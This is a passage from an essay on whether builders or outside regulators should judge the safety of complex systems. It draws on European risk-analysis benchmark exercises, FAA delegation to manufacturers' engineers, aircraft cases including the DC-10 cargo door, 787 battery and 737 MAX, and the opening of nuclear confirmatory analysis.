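*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) recalls an early European exercise on systems reliability. Each team gave an error range for its answer, and these ranges were much narrower than the spread between the teams' answers. In a hypothetical case, one team might put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 and be confident that it lay between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 20,000, while another team was equally confident of a figure near 1 in 1,000. A regulator who had only one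 of these reports would have no warning that another team could reach such a different figure.

Lauridsen and colleagues found much the same in a later exercise on a chemical site. Seven teams, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research organisation TNO, analysed a store that held up to 15,000 tonnes of refrigerated ammonia for a fertiliser factory. They had the same documents, site visit and answers from staff, but their estimates of how often accidents would happen and how much harm they would do differed widely. The teams agreed more about priorities. Those that ranked accidents by probability largely put them in the same order, although teams that used a deterministic approach could reach completely different conclusions.

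Regulators usually review an analysis that already exists, but none of these exercises had outsiders do that. Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007) report one that did, in *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment*. Teams from national authorities, mainly in central and eastern Europe, reviewed the risk analysis of a Hungarian plant that handled sulphur dioxide and ethanol. Here the company under review operated the plant, and a consultant had done its analysis. The reviewers visited the plant and questioned the operator. Each team then changed the figures it disagreed with, and the organisers recalculated the risk.

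The teams' opinions varied no less than in the earlier exercises, where each team had done its own analysis from the beginning, and their final estimates differed considerably. The consultant objected that some of the reviewers' accident frequencies were unrealistic and that existing data probably could not support them. He was defending his own work, but the participants agreed that the authorities lacked reliable databases to check such figures against. The authorities also rarely had the tools or knowledge to check calculations of how a gas cloud would spread or how much harm it would do.

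Those findings favour the builders' side, though software, data and training would supply much of what the authorities lacked, and a government can buy all three. The review was still useful, because several sulphur dioxide accidents that the operator's analysis had treated as negligible looked significant to the reviewers. An outsider can raise a neglected hazard even if their estimate of it is poor. Giving the work to a single team does not remove the uncertainty, and it leaves nobody with a second answer to compare.

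The reviewers also accepted the operator's assumption that staff would react to a leak and stop it within twenty minutes. They argued at length about accident frequencies but paid this figure little attention. When the organisers tried longer times, they found that the estimated risk was much more sensitive to the delay than to other parameters. The crew who unloaded the tank wagons were the people most likely to know whether twenty minutes was realistic.

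### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with the 27 programs, has objected to handing safety to a separate group. Thomas (2013), replying to her in *Measurement + Control*, quoted a message she sent to a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2013. She was frustrated that people treated safety engineering as proving that a design is safe. She wrote that its purpose is to design safe systems, and that it is absurd to "outsource" it. She argued that engineers should analyse the hazards while they are making design decisions, because they can then simply package that work as the case for the regulator.

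This matters in practice because of timing. While the coffee machine is still a drawing, the designer can move the sensor away from the corner where scale collects at almost no cost. A reviewer who finds the same problem in a finished machine can only demand an expensive redesign or accept a patch, such as a sticker telling the office to descale. But the same objection applies to a builder's own safety department if it starts work after the design is fixed. Leveson was arguing for early analysis by the design engineers, which leaves open who should check it afterwards.

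Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, agreed with her that safety engineering should continue throughout a system's life, but added that the regulators he had dealt with still require a structured explanation of why the evidence is credible. Somebody has to read that explanation and decide whether to believe it. An outside check of this kind does not replace the designers' own analysis, so a supporter of outside review can want both.

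Outsiders could also join at the design stage, when their findings would be easiest to act on. They would learn the product by working beside the people who already knew it, as the Glasgow physicists learned to grease a thread. The risk is that they would pick up the designers' beliefs along with their skills. In the worked example, the outsiders who knew the product poorly left 46 hazards undetected. Suppose a year with the designers cut the fraction they overlook, among the hazards they are able to see, from 40 per cent to 10, but raised the share of the builder's misses that they cannot see from 10 per cent to 50. They would then leave 55. If that share rose only to 20 per cent, they would leave 28, fewer than without the year.

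## The argument for judging the builders rather than the design

A regulator that cannot redo a builder's hazard analysis can still judge whether the analysts are competent and honest, which is called second-order oversight. Downer argues that the FAA already regulates new aircraft this way and that doing so is useful. He thinks the agency replaces a technical problem it cannot solve with a social one on which it can make some progress. A senior FAA certification manager came close to admitting this in 1990, when he told a safety conference that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety".

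One reason for judging people rather than designs is that builders, like regulators, cannot establish by testing alone that a critical system is reliable enough. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, notes that a critical subsystem commonly has to run for a billion hours, on average, before it fails. Demonstrating this would take more than 114,000 years of failure-free running on one test rig, or more than 114 years on a thousand. Engineers therefore test the parts for shorter periods and calculate the rest, so they must judge whether a part and its backup could fail together. According to Downer, people in aviation widely accept that an aircraft could pass every test and still be unsafe. The computer scientist John Rushby concluded that engineers look at how hard they tried because they cannot measure how well they have done.

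The engineers best placed to make these judgements work for the manufacturer. Under second-order oversight, independent officials vouch for these engineers and rely on them to assess the aircraft's safety.

### How officials learn whom to trust

The FAA begins by choosing designees. The manufacturer usually nominates them, and the agency reviews their qualifications, experience and job performance before appointing them. Most have 15 to 20 years' experience and hold key technical posts on the aircraft they assess. Skill alone does not qualify them. An aviation engineer told Downer that some people understand the technology but care most about promotion, or cannot be trusted to do the right thing for the right reason.

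Officials learn the reputations of a manufacturer's engineers by negotiating with them throughout a project and by hearing from designees and others who is careful and who cuts corners. Regulators in other industries do the same. A regulator at Britain's Ministry of Defence said in a 1996 interview that a single organisation could contain some groups "you wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" (a slot machine) and others fit for safety-critical work. A regulator in the oil industry described asking contractors to consult the regulator before changing key people.

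Officials also hear about engineers' doubts through these contacts. Engineers argue about designs all the time, so an official has to distinguish ordinary grumbling from worry among people whose judgement their colleagues respect. Downer thinks the FAA would probably notice if such people had serious doubts about a design, or about how the company had produced it. If an official hears that the most respected flight-control engineer on a project is uneasy about a backup system, the official has a reason to examine that backup first, and may find a problem that they might have missed in the file.

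The warning depends on somebody having doubts. If the coffee machine's designer and all her colleagues believe that offices descale their boilers, an official who interviews them will hear nothing about limescale, even if the staff are honest and skilled. Second-order oversight can reveal a hazard that an engineer suspects and the company has ignored, but it is weak at catching a mistaken assumption that everyone in the company shares, unless officials also talk to people such as the repairer.

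### Talking to specialists without being one

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, give some grounds for thinking that an official who could not design a flight-control system can judge the people who do. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do original work in a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough to question its specialists and follow their answers. They started from their own field, sociology. A sociologist who studies physicists begins with almost no knowledge of physics, learns enough to hold an interesting conversation about it, and hardly ever contributes to it.

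Collins and Evans take their main example from Cumbria in north-west England, where fallout from Chernobyl contaminated the hills. The sociologist Brian Wynne had found that local farmers knew a great deal about how sheep and rainwater behaved there, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argue that it would have been enough for one side to learn to talk to the other, and that this side would then have been responsible for combining the two kinds of knowledge. In aviation, this means designers can go on thinking like designers, as long as officials learn to understand them.

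Some judgements need even less technical knowledge. Collins and Evans suggest asking whether someone has made unreliable claims before, whether their claims are consistent with one another, and whether they are suspiciously self-serving. The farmers could judge this way because they had dealt for years with the operators of the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, and they trusted the operators' statements less than a stranger would have. Officials who deal with the same manufacturer over several projects can also learn how far to trust its claims.

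Downer thinks this describes the FAA well. Its officials cannot design an airliner, but they are close enough to the small group of specialists whose opinions count in a technical dispute, the "core set", to know what those specialists think. Courts and policymakers used this kind of knowledge to settle whether smoking causes lung cancer. They settled it only when they stopped counting scientists funded by the tobacco industry, even though outsiders could not tell those scientists' work from anyone else's. By that standard, officials would also have to discount the designees, since the manufacturer pays them.

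The comparison with science is also weaker than it looks. Specialists in a scientific controversy often work for rival institutions and have reason to expose one another's mistakes, but the people who know a new airliner best are mostly colleagues. If only those colleagues can tell who understands the technology, an official must rely on what they say about each other.

Officials with design experience would depend less on the builders. Collins and Evans use the term "referred expertise" for what someone who has done original work in one field can bring to managing specialists in a related field, which is knowledge of what such work involves. They warn against stretching the idea, because scientists' opinions about fields far from their own usually rest on myths. A former structures engineer might therefore judge a team working on composite wings well but a software team poorly.

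### The advice of 1998

The FAA asked for a review of its certification work, and the National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) recommended second-order oversight as policy. Its committee noted that a manufacturer might employ up to 8,000 engineers, test pilots and inspectors on a new wide-body jet. The manufacturer might work several hundred hours for every hour the FAA had to check the design. If the ratio were 300 to 1, and checking a piece of work took a tenth as long as doing it, officials could check about one piece in thirty.

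The committee doubted that such spot checks would find faults subtle enough to have escaped the manufacturer's own team. It advised the FAA to examine the "technical qualifications and integrity" of design organisations instead. With few exceptions, applicants did not then have to show that they were qualified to produce safe designs. Under the proposal, the FAA would certify competent firms as "approved design organisations". These firms would make detailed findings of compliance themselves, and the FAA would audit the firms afterwards. The FAA would limit each approval to what the firm could do, so a company that had shown it could assess tray tables could approve only small interior parts.

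The argument was modeled on how the FAA already regulated factories. The agency evaluates a manufacturer's quality control system before production begins and audits it from time to time, without routinely inspecting each aircraft in detail. Design is harder to audit this way. An auditor in a factory can check the work of its inspectors by measuring a finished part against the approved drawing, but an auditor in a design office has no approved drawing to compare a new design with. The auditor can confirm that the engineers held their reviews, but not whether the reviews would have caught a dangerous mistake. To find that out, the FAA would still have to examine some designs in detail itself.

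The full scheme needed a change in the law, so as an interim step the committee urged the FAA to let makers of large aircraft use the company-wide delegation that makers of small aircraft already had. People had been recommending this since 1966. The arrangement was later tested with the Boeing 737 MAX. The idea of examining the organisation has since spread to AI, where *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside evaluation of developers' practices as well as their systems.

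Aviation's safety record supports the proposal less than it seems to. Of 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 whose causes investigators identified, only 12.5 per cent came from a failure of the aircraft's design or systems. But Downer attributes airliners' reliability largely to long experience with nearly identical aircraft in service, which lets engineers correct faults and keep designs stable. The record could therefore be good even if officials were poor judges of engineers.

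### Whose opinion counts, and what counts as safe

Before officials can consult the respected specialists, somebody has to decide who those specialists are. Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, objected that the central question in policy disputes is usually what will count as relevant knowledge. Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, similarly argued that Collins and Evans treated expertise as a fixed property when it depends on who is defining it. Collins and Evans can reply that their scheme would have admitted the farmers, whom the government scientists had kept out. But that reply only addresses who knows most about sheep. Wynne (2008) asks whether such disputes are about knowledge or about people's concerns and what the issue means to them.

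Crash survivability shows why this matters for safety. The aviation industry mostly defines safety by how often aircraft crash, and pays less attention to how many people survive. Yet by common estimates the impact is survivable in about 80 per cent of US airline accidents. Some estimates attribute about three in four of the deaths in those accidents to fire, smoke or toxic fumes. Campaigners have asked for smoke hoods, sprinklers, child safety seats and rear-facing seats. Airlines resist because of the cost and because passengers might be put off. Downer argues that the FAA cannot keep pushing for such equipment without abandoning its own idea of a safe aeroplane as one that does not crash.

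The FAA has required some protection, such as emergency exits and less flammable upholstery. Better conversations with designers would not have closed the remaining gap in protection, because the designers and the officials defined safety in the same way. Anyone with the accident reports can spot that gap without knowing the design, by counting how many passengers died of smoke.

### The cost of being close

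The method requires officials to spend years in friendly contact with the industry, which can make an agency lose its independence. Lawyers and economists at the University of Chicago developed the theory of regulatory capture in the 1970s. It holds that powerful industries gradually come to dominate the agencies that regulate them, often because the agencies depend on them for information. One FAA veteran said, "the industry, they really own the FAA". Capture is hard to establish from outside, since a manufacturer and the public both want aircraft that don't crash, and a lenient decision may look the same as a well-informed one. Even an honest official has a reason to avoid quarrels, because a manufacturer's engineers may stop sharing their doubts with an official who offends them.

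Public scrutiny could counter this pressure, but most people believe that officials checked the machine itself. Downer found that the FAA's public literature rarely mentions designees. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, the head of the FAA told a Senate inquiry that "there is no gray area" when the agency calls an airline safe to fly. He was speaking of an airline, but Downer sees the same false certainty in the certification of designs. Passengers who don't understand fan blades can still understand that the manufacturer pays the person who approves them, and form a view about it if told.

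Downer grants that experts can make necessary but unpopular compromises more easily when the press isn't watching, but he still favours telling the public more. When people discover the designees for themselves, they tend to suspect a scandal, and the investigations that follow push the agency to show that it follows rules instead of improving its judgement of people.

### When officials can no longer follow the conversation

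Second-order oversight takes fewer resources than repeating the builder's analysis, but it still needs officials who know enough to discuss the work with the engineers. In 1989 an internal FAA review concluded that staff had delegated practically all the certification of the flight management system on Boeing's 747-400, because they did not know the system well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements or verify compliance. Branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95 per cent of test plans. Branches dealing with more familiar technology, such as aircraft structures, delegated least.

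The FAA's staffing also fell behind. Between 1980 and 1992 its certification staff grew by 31 per cent while the number of designees they oversaw grew by 330 per cent, so each staff member supervised about eleven designees instead of three. In some of the sections that handled the most complex systems, the ratio was above thirty to one. The agency had created a group of senior specialists to keep up with new technology, and identified 23 fields that needed a specialist. A 1993 audit found that it had authorised 11 posts and filled 8.

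In 2004 auditors examined the training records of 90 certification engineers and found that 43 per cent had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification. Many had instead taken courses in subjects such as leadership and human relations. Downer reads this as a sign that the FAA sees its job as managing people. On Collins and Evans's account, however, a leadership course does not teach anyone to follow an argument about flight-control software. Officials who cannot follow it have to judge engineers by their manner and past record, which favours people who talk well.

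An agency that loses the ability to question a design team cannot quickly recover it. Interactional expertise comes from long contact with specialists, and Collins and Evans report that some sociologists never learned enough about certain fields to study them to their own satisfaction. The 1998 proposal risked this loss because the National Research Council expected it to reduce the resources the FAA needed for certification and free them for monitoring aircraft in service. If the FAA made these savings by losing the engineers who could question a design team, it would have to ask the manufacturer which of the manufacturer's employees to trust.

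## Aircraft: what happened when builders' engineers made the safety findings

Delegation puts the builders' argument into practice by having engineers who have worked on an aircraft make many of the official findings about its safety. American authorities have used private examiners since 1927, according to the FAA's history of the practice. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 let the agency appoint manufacturers' employees. Four well-documented cases show what happened to the builder's knowledge under this arrangement. In two of them, someone on the builder's side had seen the danger before anyone died.

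### How much the FAA delegated

Mead (1993), in *Aircraft Certification*, gave a House subcommittee figures on how fast delegation had grown. He was a director at the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| | Early 1980s | About ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Designees working on new large aircraft | 299 (1980) | 1,287 (1992) |
| FAA engineers and test pilots certifying them | 89 (1980) | 117 (1992) |
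| Designees per FAA employee | 3.4 | 11 |
| Share of certification work delegated | 70 to 75 per cent | 95 per cent (Boeing 747-400, certified in 1989) |

The FAA's own share of certification work fell from at least a quarter to a tenth or less. Downer cites a GAO estimate that designees were doing 90 to 95 per cent of all certification activities by 1993, and AVweb's later article *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* still put the figure above 90 per cent.

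The FAA delegated work partly because of its workload. Boeing officials told the auditors that certifying a new design took up to five times as much work as it had in the late 1950s. But the FAA also delegated work because its staff no longer understood it. They knew little about the 747-400's flight management system and ten other systems on that aircraft, including the brakes, and they delegated key analyses that the agency had kept for itself on earlier projects. Only one of the twelve FAA engineers who approved aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles attended a software course between 1990 and 1992.

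Mead nevertheless thought that certification generally produced safe designs, since design faults caused few accidents, and he credited the manufacturers for this. He was less sure that the FAA's staff added anything. In 1991 a thrust reverser, a device that slows an aircraft after landing, opened in flight on a Boeing 767 over Thailand, and 223 people died. Thai investigators concluded that nobody had tested, in flight or in a wind tunnel, what would happen if a reverser opened at high speed. The official who represented the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) on the inquiry told the auditors that the FAA had contributed little when it certified this part of the design.

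A knowledgeable outsider could still make a difference. One of the FAA's few senior specialists heard from an industry contact that Boeing's proposed 777 had no "crack stoppers", devices that keep a crack in the aircraft's skin from growing to a dangerous size. He intervened, and by his account Boeing began reviewing its tests. The FAA engineer responsible for that part of the aircraft hadn't consulted him because she believed there was no problem.

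In 2005 the FAA changed who chose the designees. A former NTSB chairman objected in Skift (2013) that qualified manufacturers could now select their own employees, whom the agency had previously picked and supervised. Under the new system, called organization designation authorization (ODA), designees work in a unit that the company manages. An engineer with doubts about a design therefore takes them first to a company manager, which weakens the personal contact between designees and officials that second-order oversight depends on.

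### The DC-10 cargo door

The rear cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 opened outward, so the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against it and only the latches kept it shut. The hold was at the same pressure as the cabin, so the floor between them only had to support the passengers and their seats. If the door came off at altitude, the air in the hold would escape and the pressure above would push down the floor, which had the tail control cables running through it.

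On 30 May 1972 McDonnell Douglas sent airlines a bulletin about the DC-10's cargo doors, after three airlines had reported that the electric latches sometimes failed. The company blamed thin wiring, recommended thicker wire and described the consequence as delayed flights. The change was optional, and American Airlines had not made it by 12 June, when the rear cargo door of one of its DC-10s came off near Windsor, Ontario. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) records that the baggage handler had struggled to close the door. The latches had not fully closed, but the door looked shut. Part of the floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the aircraft was lightly loaded, with 67 people on board, and the pilots landed it.

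About two weeks later Dan Applegate, a senior engineer at Convair, the subcontractor for the doors, wrote a memo to his managers. He thought the proposed repairs were inadequate, and according to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* he expected the design to cause the loss of aircraft over the DC-10's working life of more than twenty years. Convair never passed the warning on. *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes this to a contract clause that required Convair to object at the design stage or pay for later changes. Design News reports that the managers thought McDonnell Douglas must already know, and both explanations may be true.

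The FAA had meanwhile drafted an airworthiness directive, which would have legally required airlines to modify the door. McDonnell Douglas proposed issuing its own bulletins instead, and the FAA agreed. A directive would have been public, drawing attention to the DC-10's problem while the company was competing with Lockheed for a market that could not support them both. Fear of losing customers gave McDonnell Douglas a reason to keep a known hazard quiet, although that fear is supposed to make builders careful. Buyers abandoned the DC-10 only after several accidents.

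On 3 March 1974 the rear door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 came off soon after take-off from Paris. The floor collapsed, the control cables broke, and all 346 people on board died. The factory's records listed all the modifications to this door as complete, but investigators found that it lacked the support plate that should have prevented anyone from forcing the handle shut. The FAA issued a directive four days after the crash. In its account of the crash, the agency concedes that the false records leave it unclear whether an earlier directive would have saved the aircraft.

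The case supports the claim that builders' engineers can see hazards in a design, since Applegate saw this one clearly. But after Windsor, NTSB investigators also saw it, working from a damaged aircraft and without Applegate's memo. The NTSB recommended a lock that could not be closed unless the pins had engaged, and a way to protect the floor from a sudden loss of pressure. The designers had assumed that baggage handlers would follow the instructions printed on the door. They had also assumed that the handle would not close on a partly latched door, but a strong enough handler could force it shut by bending the mechanism.

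### The 737 rudder valve

The DC-10's builders failed to act on a warning, but nobody had worked out the danger posed by the Boeing 737's rudder. In March 1991 a United Airlines 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing 25 people. In September 1994 a USAir 737 crashed in much the same way near Pittsburgh, killing 132. A rudder that swung hard to one side could have caused either crash.

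A single hydraulic unit moved the 737's rudder. The valve inside it had two sliding tubes, one within the other, and Boeing's engineers expected that if one tube jammed, the other could cancel its effect. In 1992, before the USAir crash, a United captain checking his controls on the ground found that a rudder pedal jammed. Tests of that plane's valve showed that it could send the rudder the wrong way under some conditions, and the FAA ordered changes. But the valve recovered from the USAir wreck worked normally in the first tests.

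In 1996 an independent panel of hydraulics specialists, whom the NTSB had brought in to review the investigation, proposed a different test: chilling the unit as if it had been at high altitude, then pumping in hot fluid. When technicians tried this, the valve jammed. A Boeing engineer later examined the charts of fluid flow and suspected a fault that the test had not been designed to find. Further tests confirmed that when the outer tube stuck in certain positions, the inner tube could slide too far and let the fluid through the wrong way. A pilot who pressed the left pedal would then get right rudder, and pressing harder would not help.

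The NTSB concluded in 1999 that this reversal was the most likely cause of both crashes, and of a 1996 incident in which the pilots regained control. Boeing disputed that the evidence proved this. The test conditions were harsher than those the USAir aircraft had probably encountered, and the valve had no clear marks of a jam. Even so, the FAA eventually required a new rudder control system on every 737.

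The outside panel thought of a test that Boeing had not run and had the power to insist on it, but it took someone who knew the valve well to recognise that a dip in a flow chart was wrong. Working alone, Boeing's engineers would probably have gone on believing that one tube could always make up for the other, and the panel might have recorded a jam without realising that it could reverse the rudder.

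### The 787 battery

The Boeing 787 was the first large airliner to rely on big lithium-ion batteries, which are light and powerful but can overheat and burn. The FAA's existing rules did not cover this risk, so in 2007 it issued special conditions for the battery. Boeing's engineers, who had to show that the battery met them, calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. They also expected that if one of a battery's eight cells short-circuited, it might vent smoke but would not set fire to its neighbours. In one supporting test, technicians drove a nail into a cell to cause a short circuit. The cell smoked but did not catch fire.

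On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in an empty 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later a battery in another 787 began smoking over Japan, and the pilots made an emergency landing. The whole fleet had flown about 52,000 hours. At the predicted rate, the expected number of smoking batteries by then was:

52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

For rare events that happen independently, the chance of two or more is close to half the square of this number:

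0.0052² ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0000135, or about 1 in 74,000

Boeing's estimate is far more likely to have been wrong than right, though the airlines may have been extraordinarily unlucky. Suppose that before the fires a sceptic had thought there was only 1 chance in 1,000 that the true rate was one event in 100,000 hours, a hundred times Boeing's figure. At that rate, two or more events in 52,000 hours would happen about 10 per cent of the time, roughly 7,000 times as often as at Boeing's rate. After the second event, the sceptic should have thought the worse figure about seven times as likely as Boeing's. The events may not have been independent, because the two batteries might have shared a manufacturing defect, but a sound estimate would have allowed for that.

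The NTSB's final report in 2014 blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and the FAA for not noticing this during certification. In the Boston fire, one overheated cell had set off the others. The nail test had encouraged the engineers to believe this would not happen, but puncturing a single cell on a test bench is a poor guide to how a complete battery behaves in an aircraft. According to AVweb's summary, the board criticised the FAA for giving too little guidance and oversight, so that a critical test never took place.

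Judging the safety of the 787's battery took expertise in electrochemistry, where Boeing's engineers knew no more than outsiders could have told them. Boeing had bought the battery from a Japanese maker through a French contractor, and knowledge of how such cells fail was spread across several industries. In 2008 a standards committee published tougher tests for lithium batteries on aircraft, but the FAA had already settled its special conditions for the 787 and did not require it to pass the new tests.

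Investigators never established for certain why the cells had short-circuited. In April 2013 the FAA approved a redesign with more insulation between the cells and a steel box that vents smoke outside the aircraft. Boeing now only had to show that the aircraft would survive if a cell overheated, instead of showing that this would never happen. When a cell failed in a Japan Airlines 787 in January 2014, the damage stayed inside the battery's enclosure.

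### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design, entered service in 2017. Its larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, and in some steep manoeuvres they made the nose rise too easily. Boeing's engineers corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS used only one sensor to measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, although the aircraft carried two.

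MCAS was originally designed to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when the aircraft was also pulling unusually high g-forces. In 2016, after test flights revealed a similar problem at low speed, Boeing removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. One faulty sensor could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly in ordinary flight, and only the pilots could stop it.

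Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. It overlooked that the faulty sensor that activated MCAS would also set off a false stall warning and false speed and altitude alerts, making a quick response less likely. Boeing's pilots tested the unwanted tail movement in a simulator without these other alarms.

People at Boeing had already come close to identifying the problem. House of Representatives investigators found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer emailed a colleague to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. This was the right question, and answering it did not take deep knowledge of the aircraft. Boeing kept the single sensor because its engineers relied on the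 pilots to handle a failure.

Some of the FAA's flight-test staff learned that Boeing had increased the software's power, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency's certification engineers did not know, because Boeing had not sent them a revised safety assessment. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what pilots must learn about a new aircraft. Airline pilots received manuals that didn't mention MCAS.

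On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. The FAA's analysts then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model.

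In June 2019, FAA pilots testing Boeing's proposed repair in a simulator found another fault. If a microprocessor in the flight control computer failed in a certain way, it could push the nose down, and one of the pilots took too long to recover. Boeing had been studying these controls intensively for months, with its reputation and its most profitable product at stake. After the test, Boeing changed the software so that the aircraft's two flight computers checked each other. A few FAA pilots had found a serious fault using the builder's simulator, despite Downer's doubts about the agency's ability to judge aircraft.

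### What the reviews concluded

Mead recalled that a National Academy of Sciences committee had called delegation sound in 1980 but warned that the FAA's oversight was becoming superficial. The GAO concluded in 2004 that designees were "not only appropriate but indispensable". GAO's *FAA Needs to Strengthen the Management of Its Designee Programs* (2004) counted about 13,600 designees, including people who test pilots and examine their health, and called for the FAA to manage them better. Downer points out that the bodies that defended delegation also sometimes called its growth a significant problem.

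Reviews after 2018 were harsher. A panel of American and foreign regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. House investigators published results from a 2016 internal Boeing survey, in which 39 per cent of responding designees said they had felt undue pressure. Nearly three in ten worried about the consequences of reporting it, a fear that could keep designees from using what they know.

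The favourable reviews mainly show that the FAA could not certify airliners without the manufacturers' engineers. This is persuasive, because the FAA had about 120 engineers and test pilots for all new large aircraft, but it does not show that the agency had to delegate as much as it did. *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"* (2019), by the FAA's staff unions, recounts what managers said when the unions asked why they wanted to extend delegation further in aviation's safest period. The managers replied that Congress had called for it, that manufacturers complained the FAA was holding up their schedules, and that the agency lacked resources. In this account, they did not argue that only the builder can understand the product.

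After the MAX crashes, a contributor to the Cato Institute defended delegation on grounds of cost. He argued that a public body able to question every design decision would be far too expensive and would always ask for more safety than the public would pay for. But he also thought that delegation was closer to no regulation than people realised, and that manufacturers avoided the public scrutiny they would face if everyone knew they were certifying themselves.

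### The law and practice in 2026

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened the rules on delegation but did not end it. The FAA must now approve each person whom a large manufacturer selects for its ODA unit, and managers who interfere with the unit's work face civil penalties. A manufacturer must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the assumptions about how people will behave. The last two requirements would have applied to MCAS.

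Much of this resembles what critics had asked for. Almond, writing in a law journal after the MAX accidents, wanted closer control of designees, better training for the FAA engineers who oversee them, and the political will to pay for both. Congress can require closer control by law, but training engineers takes years.

An expert panel created by the Act reported on Boeing in February 2024. It thought Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had made retaliation against designees less likely, but found that managers could still influence an engineer's pay and layoff ranking. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because its bolts were missing when the plane left the factory. This was a manufacturing error, not a faulty safety finding, but it led the FAA to put more inspectors in Boeing's factories.

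In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. It also let Boeing resume signing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The agency had taken this power away after the MAX crashes and later manufacturing problems. Signing these certificates requires checking that a finished aircraft matches its approved design, which is a less demanding delegated task than judging the design itself.

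### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Despite these failures, airliners rarely crash, and design is seldom the cause when they do. Supporters of delegation can take this as evidence that builders' engineers analyse hazards well, but Downer disagrees. He argues that nobody, however well they know a new aircraft, can predict from tests and calculations alone that it will be as reliable as airliners turn out to be. In his view, the predictions come true because a new airliner is mostly the same as earlier ones. In a process he calls "actuarial more than it is predictive", engineers start from how often the earlier aircraft failed, check that the changes will not make matters worse, and expect a similar record.

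This works because manufacturers change their designs slowly. Computerised flight controls and composite materials were both expected to save weight and fuel, but airliner manufacturers did not adopt them until air forces had used them for decades. Airlines also fly large numbers of nearly identical aircraft for most of the day, so rare faults eventually appear. Two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954 because cracks had started at the corners of their square windows, a weakness that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Boeing collects such lessons in a volume called *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers consult when planning a new aircraft, so at least some of the knowledge that keeps airliners safe is written down.

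The four cases largely fit this explanation. The DC-10 was new when its door failed, and the 787's battery and MCAS were new features with little service history. The 737's rudder valve was old, but its fault was so rare that nobody understood it until after almost thirty years of flying and at least one crash. Service experience also helps only if people act on it. The Windsor accident had shown what a badly latched door could do to a DC-10, but 346 people still died in the Paris crash. The FAA says it did not review the cargo doors of other airliners until 1989, after a door opened on a United Airlines 747 and nine passengers died. A similar door had opened on a Pan Am 747 two years earlier.

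Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner that departed from the usual design. It flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners, and needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that tilted down for landing. Only 14 entered service, and in 27 years they made about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a fatal crash near Paris in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence for that figure, but an airliner that averages one crash per million flights would have only about a 5 per cent chance of crashing in 50,000. Concorde's engineers knew the aircraft intimately, but neither they nor the officials who approved it had an earlier fleet of supersonic airliners to learn from.

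## Reactors: whether outsiders could rebuild the vendor's knowledge

Nuclear regulators have less experience to draw on than aviation regulators. Downer attributes the reliability of airliners to long service by large numbers of nearly identical aircraft. The world has only a few hundred power reactors, of many designs, and serious accidents are rare, so safety decisions depend more heavily on calculation. Several governments have paid for their own test rigs and computer programs to let officials check the vendor's calculations. This makes the industry a good test of whether outsiders can rebuild a builder's knowledge.

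In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, water flows past tens of thousands of thin metal tubes packed with uranium fuel and carries the heat away. The tube metal, called cladding, holds in the radioactive material. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down because the products of fission continue to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident, an emergency cooling system has to refill the vessel within a minute or so, or the fuel will overheat and may melt. Engineers predict the course of these accidents with large computer programs known as codes.

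### Confirmatory analysis, step by step

When the NRC's staff make their own calculation to check a vendor's, they call it a confirmatory analysis. It proceeds roughly as follows, according to NRC's *Confirmatory Analysis Job Aid* (2016), a guide for staff who review new reactors:

1. The vendor submits its safety analysis, including its methods and assumptions.
2. A reviewer decides whether a second calculation is worth doing. Good reasons include a new feature that the NRC has never approved, an unusual method, or a small margin between the predicted result and the limit. The reviewer's branch chief has to agree.
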